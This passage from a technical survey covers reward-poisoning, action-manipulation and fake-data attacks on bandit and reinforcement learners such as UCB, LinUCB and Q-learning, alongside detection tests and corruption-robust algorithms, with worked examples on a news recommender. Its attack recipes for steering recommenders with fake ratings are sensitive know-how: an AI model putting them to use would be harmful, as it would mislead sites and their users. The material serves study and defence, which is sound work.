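Attackers often cannot alter any reward they choose by any amount they choose. If the number of rounds, T, is known, Zuo's simplest attack alters each rival's reward only once, the first time the rival is shown, lowering it to more than 3σ√(ln T) below the target's average. With σ = 0.5, a usual setting for clicks, and T = 100,000, that gap is about 5.1, so the log would have to record roughly minus five clicks from one reader. Jun and colleagues acknowledged that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis.

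*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who can't change the rewards but can swap the arm the learner picks for another, so that the learner attributes the second arm's reward to the first. An attacker who knew the arms' average rewards would swap any arm other than the target for the worst arm. Liu and Lai's attacker doesn't know them, so it looks for the worst arm as it goes, by choosing the arm with the lowest plausible average. Against UCB, the number of swaps grows like log T over T rounds, provided that the target isn't the worst arm. If it is, swaps can't make the other arms look worse than the target, and Liu and Lai prove that a logarithmic number of swaps can't make UCB pick the target in all but a logarithmic number of rounds. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) extends the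 attack to LinUCB, again with a logarithmic number of swaps, whether or not the attacker knows the environment.

A site can also check for tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposed a test that compares each arm's averages over time. If, allowing for chance, an arm averaged between 0.8 and 1 early on and between 0.4 and 0.6 later, no single true average fits both, and the test raises an alarm. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB triggers the alarm easily because it leaves each arm's first reward genuine and then lowers the average. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually detected this attack.

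Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that the test rarely catches. It makes a rival arm's first reward very low and subtracts the same amount from each of that arm's later rewards, so the arm looks as if it was always bad. The attack doesn't do this to the arm the learner picks in the first round, because the attacker has no earlier reward to compare it with. If that first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than β(1), the margin for a single observation, no undetected attack on UCB or ε-greedy is likely to succeed. If the gap is smaller, the attack works with high probability, and the total change to the rewards grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. With ten arms, δ = 0.05 and the noise level used in the simulations (σ = 0.1), β(1) is about 0.36.

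For clicks, with σ = 0.5, β(1) is about 1.8. A click is worth at most 1, so the first reward cannot exceed the target's average by that much, and the theorem does not rule out a stealthy attack. But the stealthy attack would need rewards far below zero, so the results don't show whether the test protects a site that learns from clicks.

### Adding fake records

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, pointed out that an attacker can register fake accounts but can't keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. Their attacker can only add false records to the genuine ones, for any arm and with rewards that the site would accept.

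Suppose a rival has 1,000 ratings with an average of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1,000 fake zeros lowers the average to 0.3, and adding 5,000 lowers it to 0.1, but no number of zeros lowers it to 0. The attack therefore works only if the target's average, minus a safety margin, is above the lowest possible reward when the attacker adds the fake ratings. When this condition holds, the attacker waits until UCB has tried a rival often enough for the rival's bonus to be small, then adds a batch of the lowest ratings. UCB doesn't try that rival again during the run. The number of fake ratings grows like log T. A second version adds them in small batches with pauses in between, in case one large batch would look suspicious.

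Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated recommender built from film ratings, with ten films and the least popular one as the target. After a million records, including the fake ones, UCB had picked the target 99.68% of the time. When they added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB picked the target 0.02% of the time. The attack needs more fake records if real users also rate films that the site did not recommend, because those ratings dilute the fake ones. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake records needed may grow in proportion to T.

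Fake reviewers often praise their own product instead of criticizing competitors' products. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, found conditions under which this is the right strategy. Their attacker can add fake records only to the log the learner starts from, before the site launches, and the target's average reward is close to the lowest possible. Lowering the rivals' averages isn't enough in this case, because they can't go far below the target's.

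The attacker has to raise the target's average by some amount ρ, which takes about ρT fake top ratings because the learner will later collect around T genuine ones. Each rival then needs about 9σ² ln T / ρ² fake bottom ratings to use up its bonus. A larger ρ requires more fake ratings for the target and fewer for its rivals. At the ρ that minimizes the total, two thirds of the fake records are top ratings for the target, and the total grows like T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). The paper proves that any attack on UCB with a total this close to the minimum must split its records in about the same way.

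That growth is slower than T, but the attack can still require many fake records. With ten films, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000, or one for every eight rounds. The experiments targeted *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, and the attack made UCB recommend it in every round after launch. This learner used its starting log without filtering or auditing it, and the paper does not establish how well the attack would work on a site that did.

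## 2018 to 2026: bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme published *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* in 2018, the same year as Jun and colleagues' attacks. They and later authors developed algorithms that keep a learner's losses in proportion to the corruption budget C, but the guarantees depend on how C is measured and often require the learner to know it.

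### Wider error margins

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. The learner shows all the headlines in turn and keeps an average for each, with an error margin of about √(log T / n) after n showings. When one headline's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their margins, the learner permanently drops the one with the lower average. Without corruption, it drops a headline that is worse than the best by Δ after about log T / Δ² showings, which adds about log T / Δ to its regret.

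Dropping arms permanently also makes the learner easy to fool. An attacker who falsifies the first O(log T) rewards can get the best arm dropped, and the learner will never try it again.

Changes that total C can move an average over n showings by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can widen each margin by that amount. Suppose gossip draws a click from 50% of visitors and a story from 40%, and C is 100. Ignoring chance, the attacker can shrink the visible gap to 0.1 − 100/n, and the learner waits until this exceeds the two added margins, 200/n. That happens after 3,000 showings of each headline, when the site has lost 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 clicks, or three times C. If the gap were half as large, the learner would need twice as many showings, but each would lose half as many clicks, so the loss would again be 300. However, the wider margins delay the learner's choice and lose clicks even if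 nobody attacks.

### Several speeds at once

The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues doesn't need C as an input. It runs about log T copies of elimination in parallel, called layers, and each layer keeps its own averages. In each round the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that layer selects a headline and learns from the result.

The slow layers receive little of the corruption. If the attacker's changes total 64, then layer 6, which runs in one round out of 64, receives about one unit on average. The attacker can't aim at layer 6 because in this model it is a weak adversary, meaning that it commits to its changes before the learner draws a layer. The attacker may well fool the fast layers, so whenever a slow layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too.

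The regret bound multiplies by C because the learner has to wait for a slow layer. Suppose layer 6 needs to show each headline 1,000 times before it can drop the worse one. That takes 2,000 of its own rounds, or about 128,000 rounds overall. If corrupted rewards mislead the fast layers, they may show the worse headline in nearly all of those rounds and lose about 12,800 clicks. Without corruption, the 1,000 showings would have lost 100 clicks. The loss is 128 times as large, which is the number of arms K (2) times C (64). Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem's corruption term is also K × C times the ordinary regret.

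### Adding instead of multiplying

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gave a regret bound in which the amount of corruption is added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. Before each epoch, it estimates the gap between each arm's average reward and the best arm's, using only rewards from the previous epoch. It then pulls arms at random, with probabilities set so that an arm with an estimated gap of g gets about λ/g² pulls, where λ is a constant. An arm that looks bad still gets a few pulls, so it can recover if the attacker had lowered its rewards.

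Suppose the attacker's planned changes to an arm total C in an epoch of N rounds. Because the learner draws at random, the arm's average moves by only about C/N, however rarely the learner draws it. The error distorts the next epoch, but its effect on the estimates then shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the epochs grow by a factor of four. The damage therefore halves each time, and its sum stays bounded. Each unit of corruption costs regret of order K in total, so the bound is of order

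KC + (sum of log T / Δ over the worse arms)

with one more, slowly growing factor on the second term.

The factor K reflects a loss that the algorithm can actually suffer. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, one arm always pays 1 and the others pay 0. The attacker sets the good arm's reward to 0 for a whole epoch, so all the arms look equal, and in the next epoch the learner plays each of them on the order of C times. The constants are also large. The proof uses λ = 1024 × ln(8K log₂T / δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With two headlines, a million visitors and δ = 1%, the first epoch alone takes about 21,000 visitors.

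No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C when an attacker can change the rewards by a total of C. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, the attacker can make them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average even if it knows C.

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, reached this limit without the factor K. They wanted the "best of both worlds", an algorithm with logarithmic regret when each arm has a fixed average reward and regret of order √(KT) when the rewards follow no pattern. Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF draws arms at random and divides what it observes by the probability of the draw, but an arm's probability falls with the square of the shortfall in its estimated total. An arm that is worse by Δ per round has a shortfall of Δt after t rounds and a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). For a gap of 0.1,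 this is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. Summed over all T rounds, these probabilities come to about log T / Δ² showings of the arm, the same order as for elimination.

Let G be the sum of log T / Δ over the worse arms. Tsallis-INF has regret of order G + √(GC) on the corrupted rewards and does not require C or T as input. Measuring regret on the clean rewards instead adds at most 2C, so the total is of order G + C. The proof assumes a single best arm and bounds only the expected regret, whereas the bound of Gupta and colleagues allows ties for the best arm and holds with high probability.

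### Learning from features

A news site may have too many headlines to learn about each one separately. Linear bandit algorithms such as LinUCB treat each arm's average reward as a weighted sum of d features and estimate the weights. Each record then helps to estimate the reward of every arm, so a false record can distort all of those estimates.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) adapted elimination to this problem, against a strong adversary. Its robust phased elimination algorithm works in epochs that roughly double in length. In each epoch, the learner selects a small set of the remaining arms whose features together determine all the weights. It plays each of these arms at least a minimum number of times, so that no single record has much influence. It then estimates the weights from that epoch's data alone and drops the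 arms whose estimated rewards trail the best by more than a margin that includes C. If C is known, the regret is at most of order d√T + d^(3/2) × C, ignoring logarithms.

This method has to play the same arm many times, which is impossible if every visitor brings a new list of articles. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solved the problem by weighting the records. Their learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate, as LinUCB does, but when it fits the feature weights, each record counts only with weight

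w = min(1, α/u)

Here u is the learner's uncertainty about the arm at the time, the same quantity that sets the bonus, and α is a threshold. When a site first shows a chess article to a teenager, the resulting record is almost all its evidence about such cases, so a false click could change the estimate a lot. Because u is large, the record gets a small weight.

Changing one reward by c moves the estimate by at most w × u × c, measured on the scale the algorithm uses for its error margins. This is never more than αc, so all the changes together move the estimate by at most αC. He and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which limits the total shift to about √d, the size of the error that ordinary noise already causes.

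Earlier algorithms gave every record full weight in the estimate and widened the margins by C, which led to a regret term of dC√T. With d = 10 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 100, that term is 1,000,000, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. The new bound is of order d√T + dC, or roughly 11,000 in this example. Researchers have since applied the weighting to problems with many steps.

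Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about rewards. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (2026) allow genuine rewards that are occasionally extreme. They fit the weights with a Huber loss, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, so a single extreme reward can't dominate. If the noise has finite variance, their bound is again d√T + dC. Corruption does more damage when the noise has heavier tails. If only moments up to the 1.5th are finite, the dC term grows by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) extends corruption bounds to reward models that need not be linear, for an attacker who alters at most C rounds and acts before the learner chooses.

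### What an attacker gains by waiting for a rare draw

Suppose a learner draws a story with probability 1% in each of 10,000 rounds, so about 100 times in all, and an attacker has a budget of 50. A weak adversary must commit to its changes before seeing what the learner draws, so only about 1% of them take effect. Those total 0.5 and move the story's average reward by 0.5/100 = 0.005. A strong adversary sees the draw first and can cut the reward by 0.5 each time the learner draws the story. It uses the same budget but moves the average by 0.5, a hundred times as much.

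For linear bandits with d features, Liu and colleagues showed that each unit of corruption adds regret of order √d against a weak adversary and of order d against a strong one. With 100 features, √d is 10 and d is 100. Their algorithm resembles robust phased elimination, but it draws an arm at random in every round instead of following a schedule, so a weak adversary can't predict each arm. They also proved that every deterministic algorithm incurs regret of order d per unit of corruption on some problem, even against a weak adversary.

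A simple case shows where the d comes from. Suppose there are d unrelated arms, only one of which is good, and a strong adversary sets the good arm's reward to zero the first C times the learner plays it. Since any arm might be the good one, the learner has to play each one about C times, which adds about dC to its regret. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret, even if it knows C.

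Waiting to see which arm is drawn also helps an adversary when the genuine rewards follow no fixed pattern. Exp3 and similar algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm, so a change to the reward of an arm drawn with probability 1% is multiplied by 100. This does no harm on average against a weak adversary, which commits to its changes before the draw, because only one in a hundred of its planned changes to that arm takes effect. A strong adversary can wait until the arm is drawn, so every change it makes there takes effect and is multiplied by 100.

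Liu and colleagues limited this effect, but their regret bound was of order √(d³T) + dC. Di and Gu reduced it to d√T + dC in 2026. For 100 features and a million rounds, √(d³T) is 1,000,000, which guarantees nothing, while d√T is 100,000. Their algorithm gives every arm a "radius" that never shrinks and limits how far one observed reward can move the estimates. This biases the estimates, so the rule for choosing probabilities includes a term that cancels the bias. If there are infinitely many arms, the method first replaces them with a finite list whose length grows exponentially with d, and no fast algorithm with the same bound is known yet.

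The table leaves out logarithmic factors. S is the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, and regret is on the clean rewards.

| Problem | Algorithm | Adversary | Needs C? | Regret at most of order | Lower bound on the effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | Layers, Lykouris and colleagues | Weak | No | S + KCS | C |
| K separate arms | BARBAR, Gupta and colleagues | Weak | No | S + KC | C |
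| K separate arms | Tsallis-INF, Zimmert and Seldin | Weak | No | S + C | C |
| Linear, fixed weights | Phased elimination, Bogunovic and colleagues | Strong | Yes | d√T + d^(3/2) × C | dC |
| Linear, fixed weights | Weighted records, He and colleagues | Strong | Yes | d√T + dC | dC |
| Linear, fixed weights | Randomised elimination, Liu and colleagues | Weak | Yes | d√T + √d × C | √d × C |
| Linear, arbitrary weights | Liu and colleagues | Weak | Yes | d√T + √d × C | √d × C |
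| Linear, arbitrary weights | Di and Gu | Strong | Yes | d√T + dC | dC |

### Why the cheap attacks do not contradict these bounds

The earlier attack on UCB1 promoted a headline with a 40% click rate over a rival with 60%, for a total change of at most 3,300 over a million rounds. The bounds in the table seem to rule this out. Suppose that a learner's regret is at most R + kC, and that the attacker's target is worse than the best arm by D. If the learner picks the target in nearly all T rounds, its regret is about DT. Therefore

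DT ≤ R + kC, so C ≥ (DT − R)/k

Here D is 0.2. If R is 2,000 and k is 2, values chosen only for illustration, the attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least 9,000 over 100,000 rounds and 99,000 over a million. The total required grows in proportion to T.

No such bound holds for UCB1, so it fails at a much lower level of corruption. Its regret stays small up to that level and then jumps to nearly DT.

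The C in this inequality must be the same C that the bound uses, which matters for BARBAR. Suppose an attacker lowers the rival's reward by 0.3 whenever BARBAR draws it, as in the oracle attack. BARBAR then draws the rival a number of times that grows only like log² T, and an attacker who sees the draws needs to change rewards only in those rounds. An attacker who can't see them has to plan the same change in every round, for a total that grows in proportion to T and reaches 30,000 over 100,000 rounds. Gupta and colleagues' bound uses this larger total, so it holds even when a strong adversary takes over BARBAR with small total changes. Against UCB1, which is deterministic, the two totals can be equal.

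The bound from He and colleagues uses the smaller total, so an attacker who sees the draws must add corruption in proportion to T. But the bound holds only if the learner has allowed for that much corruption in advance.

### The price of not knowing C

The learner in He et al. needs an estimate C̄ of C to set its threshold. If C is at most C̄, regret is at most of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than T. A natural choice is C̄ = √T, because the bound then stays of order d√T, the same as without corruption. Over a million rounds, this bound holds for C up to 1,000.

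Bogunovic and colleagues proved that some such limit is unavoidable against a strong adversary. If a learner's regret is at most R₀ without an attack, and a story is worse than gossip by 0.5, the learner can show the story at most 2R₀ times. If the story is instead better by 0.5, but an attacker subtracts 1 from its reward whenever the learner shows it, the learner receives the same rewards and still shows the story at most 2R₀ times. The attacker has changed the rewards by at most 2R₀ in total, and the learner loses 0.5 in almost every round.

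The less a learner loses when nobody attacks, the less corruption a strong adversary may need to take it over, as earlier attacks on no-regret learners had suggested. To withstand an unknown corruption budget proportional to T, a learner would have to accept losses proportional to T even without an attack. He and colleagues showed that, with d features, a budget of order R₀/d is enough to take over the learner, and their own algorithm can withstand about that much.

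Bogunovic and colleagues also adapted robust phased elimination to an unknown C. The learner begins with a large allowance for corruption and halves it as the epochs get longer. This adds a term of order C² to the regret, so 100 units of corruption may increase it by around 10,000, and the guarantee is no longer useful when C reaches about √T. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) gives an attack that also defeats this algorithm. On linear problems where such an attack is possible, it makes the learner pick the target arm in all but a number of rounds that grows like √T.

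Bogunovic and colleagues ran simulations with 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and C = 150. To give the attacker a fair chance, they delayed the attack until the learner's allowance had fallen below 150. The defence made little difference to average regret, but in the worst two of ten runs, the regret of robust phased elimination levelled off while that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing in proportion to time.

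*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) reports a clearer trade-off for another algorithm that isn't given the corruption level C. This algorithm had more regret than ordinary algorithms when there was no corruption, but far less once C reached 180. Its regret was then only slightly higher than that of a version that was given C.

Not knowing C worsens the regret bound much less when the adversary is weak. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF do not use C. For linear bandits, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to convert an algorithm that needs to know C into one that doesn't. According to He and colleagues, applying this method to their algorithm leaves the regret bound at d√T + dC, where C is now the weak adversary's total corruption.

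Varied visitors can also make up for not knowing C, even against a strong adversary. Bogunovic and colleagues studied a greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the highest estimate. If the arms' features vary randomly enough from round to round, the learner gathers evidence about every feature without deliberately exploring. After t rounds, corruption can shift its estimates by only about C/t, which adds up to about C log T over all rounds. The attacker in the proof above succeeded because the learner stopped showing the story and so stopped learning about it, which can't happen here. If the features vary little, the guarantee becomes much weaker.

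The greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with C = 150 in a test with 1,682 films, 30 of which were available in each round. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks may exist.

### Checking some of the rewards

In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi and colleagues (2022) let the learner check a limited number of rewards. A shop, for example, might confirm with its payment provider that a sale took place. If the learner relies only on rewards it has checked, changes to the others have no effect, however large.

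The number of checks can be small. To estimate a headline's click rate to within 0.05, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, a site needs about 2,900 checked showings. Estimates this precise can distinguish two headlines whose rates differ by 0.1, and the site can then stop checking. Rangi and colleagues proved that on the order of log T checks are enough to restore logarithmic regret against any amount of corruption, and that no learner can achieve this with a lower order of checks.

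A site that can make only B checks can estimate each headline's click rate to within roughly 1/√B. It may therefore settle on a headline whose rate is about that much below the best one's, and lose around T/√B clicks over T rounds. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the loss is around 10,000 clicks, however large the attack. This works only if the attacker can't falsify the results of the checks, just as Everitt and colleagues' robot needs truthful answers to the questions it asks in the kitchen.

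## 2019 to 2021: forcing a chosen policy on a reinforcement learner

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit problem, an attacker can change an action's Q-value without changing the action's own reward, because the Q-value also depends on what follows the action.

On the news site, an attacker who wants curious readers to see gossip can cut the reward for stories by just over 0.26 or trigger the pop-up after them, as before. The attacker can also add just over 0.289 fake clicks to every page a bored reader opens, which matches the bonus that the gossip publisher paid openly. The fake clicks favour gossip because gossip bores readers, even though both headlines still earn their true rewards from curious readers.

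Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out when this kind of indirect attack can force any outcome. Their victim uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. The attacker can falsify rewards in only some states. Suppose a change to the target actions' rewards in those states raises the target action's Q-value relative to every alternative in every other state. The attacker can then scale up that change until it outweighs any true rewards. Whether such a change exists depends only on the transitions and the discount factor.

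### The cheapest poisoned environment

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) framed the choice among such changes as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the true MDP that makes the target policy's long-run average reward per step exceed every other policy's by a set margin. An extended version from later that year also covers discounted rewards.

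The attacker cannot in practice check the margin against every policy, since even 100 states with two actions each give 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the target policy's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, of which there are 100 in this example.

The proof starts from a target policy that beats all its neighbours. In every state, its action then has a higher Q-value than any alternative, so the policy is optimal. Now take a policy that differs from the target in ten states. Because the target is better, there is at least one of those states where switching to the target's action does not lower the score. Make that switch, then find another among the remaining nine, and so on. The score never falls, and the last policy before the target is a neighbour, which trails the target by at least the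 margin. The policy with ten differences scored no higher than that neighbour, so it trails by at least the margin too. (The proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever policy it follows.)

If the attacker changes only rewards, and only for actions outside the target policy, the cheapest attack cuts the reward for action a in state s by

χ(s, a) = max(0, [score of the neighbour − score of the target + margin] / μ(s))

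Here the neighbour is the policy that takes a in state s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of steps it spends in s. Suppose the neighbour earns 0.02 more per step than the target, the margin is 0.03, and the neighbour spends 10% of its steps in s. The cut then has to be (0.02 + 0.03) / 0.1 = 0.5. If the neighbour visited s more often, a smaller cut would be enough because it would apply on more steps.

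This attack exists for every target policy. An attacker who may also change the rewards of the target's own actions can sometimes succeed with smaller changes. On the news site, they could lower the reward for stories by 0.13 and raise all other rewards by 0.13. With γ = 0.9, a change of 0.13 on every page adds up to 1.3 over a visit, so the value of always showing stories falls from 4 to 2.7, and the value of gossip rises from 1.4 to 2.7. A slightly larger change makes gossip the better choice, so the largest single change is half as big as when the attacker changes only the rewards for stories.

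Rakhsha and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much an attack must change the rewards. If the largest χ is X, any successful reward attack must change at least one reward by αX/2 or more, where α measures how much the possible destinations of different actions overlap. It is 1 if every action leads to the same states with the same probabilities, and 0 if two actions have no destination in common. In one of their test environments, each action leads to its intended state 90% of the time and to a random state otherwise, which gives α = 0.1. A successful attack there must change at least one reward by X/20 or more, but need not change any reward by more than X.

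### When changing the transitions is not enough

The attacker can make a rival action less attractive without changing rewards by sending the agent to a worse state after it takes that action. Rakhsha and colleagues use the state with the lowest value under the target policy. On the news site this is the bored state, and the attacker does not need to trigger the pop-up after every story. If the pop-up follows a fraction q of stories, showing one story and then gossip is worth 1.66 − 0.36q, which is less than gossip's 1.4 once q exceeds about 72%.

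Changing the transitions can fail when the rival action has a high immediate reward. If 60% of curious readers clicked on stories, a story would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 even if the pop-up followed every one. The attacker would then also have to stop gossip from boring readers. If every action earned the same reward in every state, no change to the transitions could make one policy better than another. Changing the transitions is guaranteed to work if the target action, with the future it leads to, is worth sufficiently more than each rival action followed by the worst state. The difference has to be larger when the agent takes longer to travel between states under the target policy.

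In the extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change both rewards and transitions, and the attacker tries to keep the weighted total of the changes small. Suppose reward changes have a weight of 3 and probability changes a weight of 1. Cutting the reward for stories by 0.26 then adds 0.78 to the total. Triggering the pop-up after 72% of stories adds 1.44, because it raises one probability by 0.72 and lowers another by the same amount. If the reward weight were 6, the cut would add 1.56 and the attacker would do better with the pop-up. In larger problems the attacker can mix the two, first shifting the rival action's transitions away from the most valuable states, where a change in probability does the most damage, and then cutting the reward once that does the same damage with a smaller weighted change.

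The simulations used a chain of four states in which the target policy always moves right. Attacks that could alter rewards were always possible, though a larger margin required larger changes. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85 when the agent maximised its average reward, and above 0.75 when it discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99. The search for transition attacks was approximate, so a better search might raise these limits. Joint attacks could succeed with much smaller changes than attacks on rewards or transitions alone.

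Transition and joint attacks took longer to compute, however. On a chain of 100 states, finding a reward attack took 0.6 seconds, a transition attack 127 seconds and a joint attack 273 seconds. Changing where the target policy leads also changes how often the agent visits each state, so the equations multiply unknown probabilities by unknown visit rates, which makes them harder to solve. If the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards and transitions alone, the problem splits into a small convex problem for each action the policy doesn't take. The joint attack then took 1.3 seconds to find, but it required much larger changes to the rewards and transitions than the unrestricted one.

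### From a planner to a learner

An online learner never receives the poisoned MDP as a whole, so the attacker answers each of its actions with a reward and next state drawn from it. As in the oracle attack on bandits, the learner's own competence does the rest. Rakhsha and colleagues measure success by the average mismatch, the share of steps in which the learner's action differs from the target policy's. For a learner that maximises average reward, they proved that the expected mismatch over T steps is at most

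μ_max × (regret + 2V_max) / (margin × T)

Regret is the learner's expected regret in the poisoned environment, and V_max is the largest advantage or disadvantage that a starting state gives under the target policy. μ_max is the largest share of steps that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. Suppose μ_max is 0.5, the margin is 0.1 and the term in brackets is 2,000 after 100,000 steps. The learner deviates at most 10,000 times, or in 10% of steps. If the term in brackets grows like the square root of T, the limit falls to 1% of steps after ten million steps.

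The average change an attacker makes per step also falls towards zero, but only if the attack does not change the target policy's own rewards and transitions. Suppose the site shows stories to curious readers on 500 of its first 10,000 pages. An attacker who cuts only the reward for stories changes the rewards by a total of about 130. One who changes every reward by 0.13 makes a total change of 1,300, and adds another 0.13 with every further page. The attack that needs the smallest change against a planner therefore makes the larger total change against a learner.

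Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on Q-learning and on UCRL, a relative of UCB for MDPs, without using any knowledge of either algorithm. Both learners came to follow the target policy. The average attack cost was low when the attack left the target actions alone, while the unrestricted attack's total cost grew in proportion to time. The mismatch with the target policy kept falling for UCRL but levelled off for Q-learning, because Q-learning kept exploring at a constant rate of 0.001. These experiments do not establish which kinds of learner are easiest to attack.

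### When each change has a maximum size

Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker can cut a reward by as much as the target policy requires. In the work on reward poisoning by Zhang and colleagues from the same year, the attacker can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which updates its table after each step as follows:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)]

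In this formula, α is the learning rate. If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, each Q-value eventually rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that no sequence of changes can move the Q-values further in the long run, even if the attacker reads the Q-table before every change. Huang and Zhu had already proved the same limit for attackers who always falsify the reward for a given action in a given state in the same way.

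With γ = 0.9, each Q-value can move by up to 10Δ. The attacker can lower the best action's value by that much and raise the target action's value by the same amount, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 20Δ. This gives two limits below which attacks fail, and a third limit comes from an attack that Zhang and colleagues constructed:

| Size of each change | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
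| Below Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state | The learner settles on the truly optimal policy |
| Below Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap between the best action and the target action | The attacker fails in at least one state, though the learner may not find the optimal policy |
| Above Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap between the best action and the target action | The attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy |

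Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only relevant gap is 0.5. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.1/2 × 0.5 = 0.025, so any attack that changes rewards by less than this will fail. Δ₃ is 1.9/2 × 0.5 = 0.475, so an attack that can change rewards by more than this can succeed. The constructed attack closes the gap by moving each of the two Q-values by 0.25. A reward has to change by up to 0.25 to move its own action's Q-value, and by up to another 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to offset a change in the next state's value, for a total of up to 0.475.

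These theorems don't determine the outcome between 0.025 and 0.475. On the news site, the gap between stories and gossip is 4 − 1.4 = 2.6, so Δ₂ is 0.13 and Δ₃ is 2.47. The attack that changes every reward by just over 0.13 works, so the lower limit is exact in this case and the upper one is far higher than necessary. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gave an exact test in linear MDPs for attackers who want to keep the total change small.

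Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have very different values. This helps only if the attacker's maximum change does not grow with the difference between those values. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, gives no protection against an attacker who can then make changes ten times as large.

### Why a fixed attack can be slow

Even an attack that is certain to work may take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states. The agent starts next to a goal at the right-hand end, and it receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep moving left into the wall. In that state, with γ = 0.9, the true value of moving right is 0.385 and that of moving left is 0.247. The gap of about 0.139 gives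 Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132.

In a non-adaptive attack, the false reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the learner's current estimates. The target policy moves right in the middle of the chain, so the false rewards must favour that move. Once the learner has learned to move right, it reaches the leftmost state only by exploring. If it picks a random direction in 10% of its steps, it moves left 5% of the time. Its first net move to the left takes 20 steps on average, the second 400 and the third 7,620. One more state would add about 145,000 steps.

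In 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps, with changes of up to 0.2, the learner's policy differed from the target for an average of 9,430 steps.

The *Fast Adaptive Attack* reads the learner's Q-table and teaches one state at a time:

1. The attacker ranks the states where it wants a particular action by their distance from the start, and begins with the farthest.
2. It works out the quickest route to that state and uses false rewards to teach the learner to follow it.
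3. When the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action there.
4. The attacker moves on to the next state on the list and never undoes an action it has already taught.

In the chain, the attacker first rewards moves to the left, then teaches the learner to run into the wall, and finally teaches it to move right in the other states. The order matters because a learner already taught to move right in the second state from the left would turn back before reaching the leftmost one. At every step, the attacker makes the smallest reward change that puts a desired action at the top of the learner's ranking, or an unwanted action below a desired one. With changes of up to 1, the learner's policy differed from the target for only 30.4 steps on average.

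That attacker could make changes five times as large as the non-adaptive one could, so the comparison is not quite fair. Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of 3 to 12 states, allowing every attacker changes of up to 2. The best non-adaptive attack they found still took time that grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time for adaptive attacks grew linearly. But with changes of at most 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones on the five-state chain.

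### What the fast attack needs

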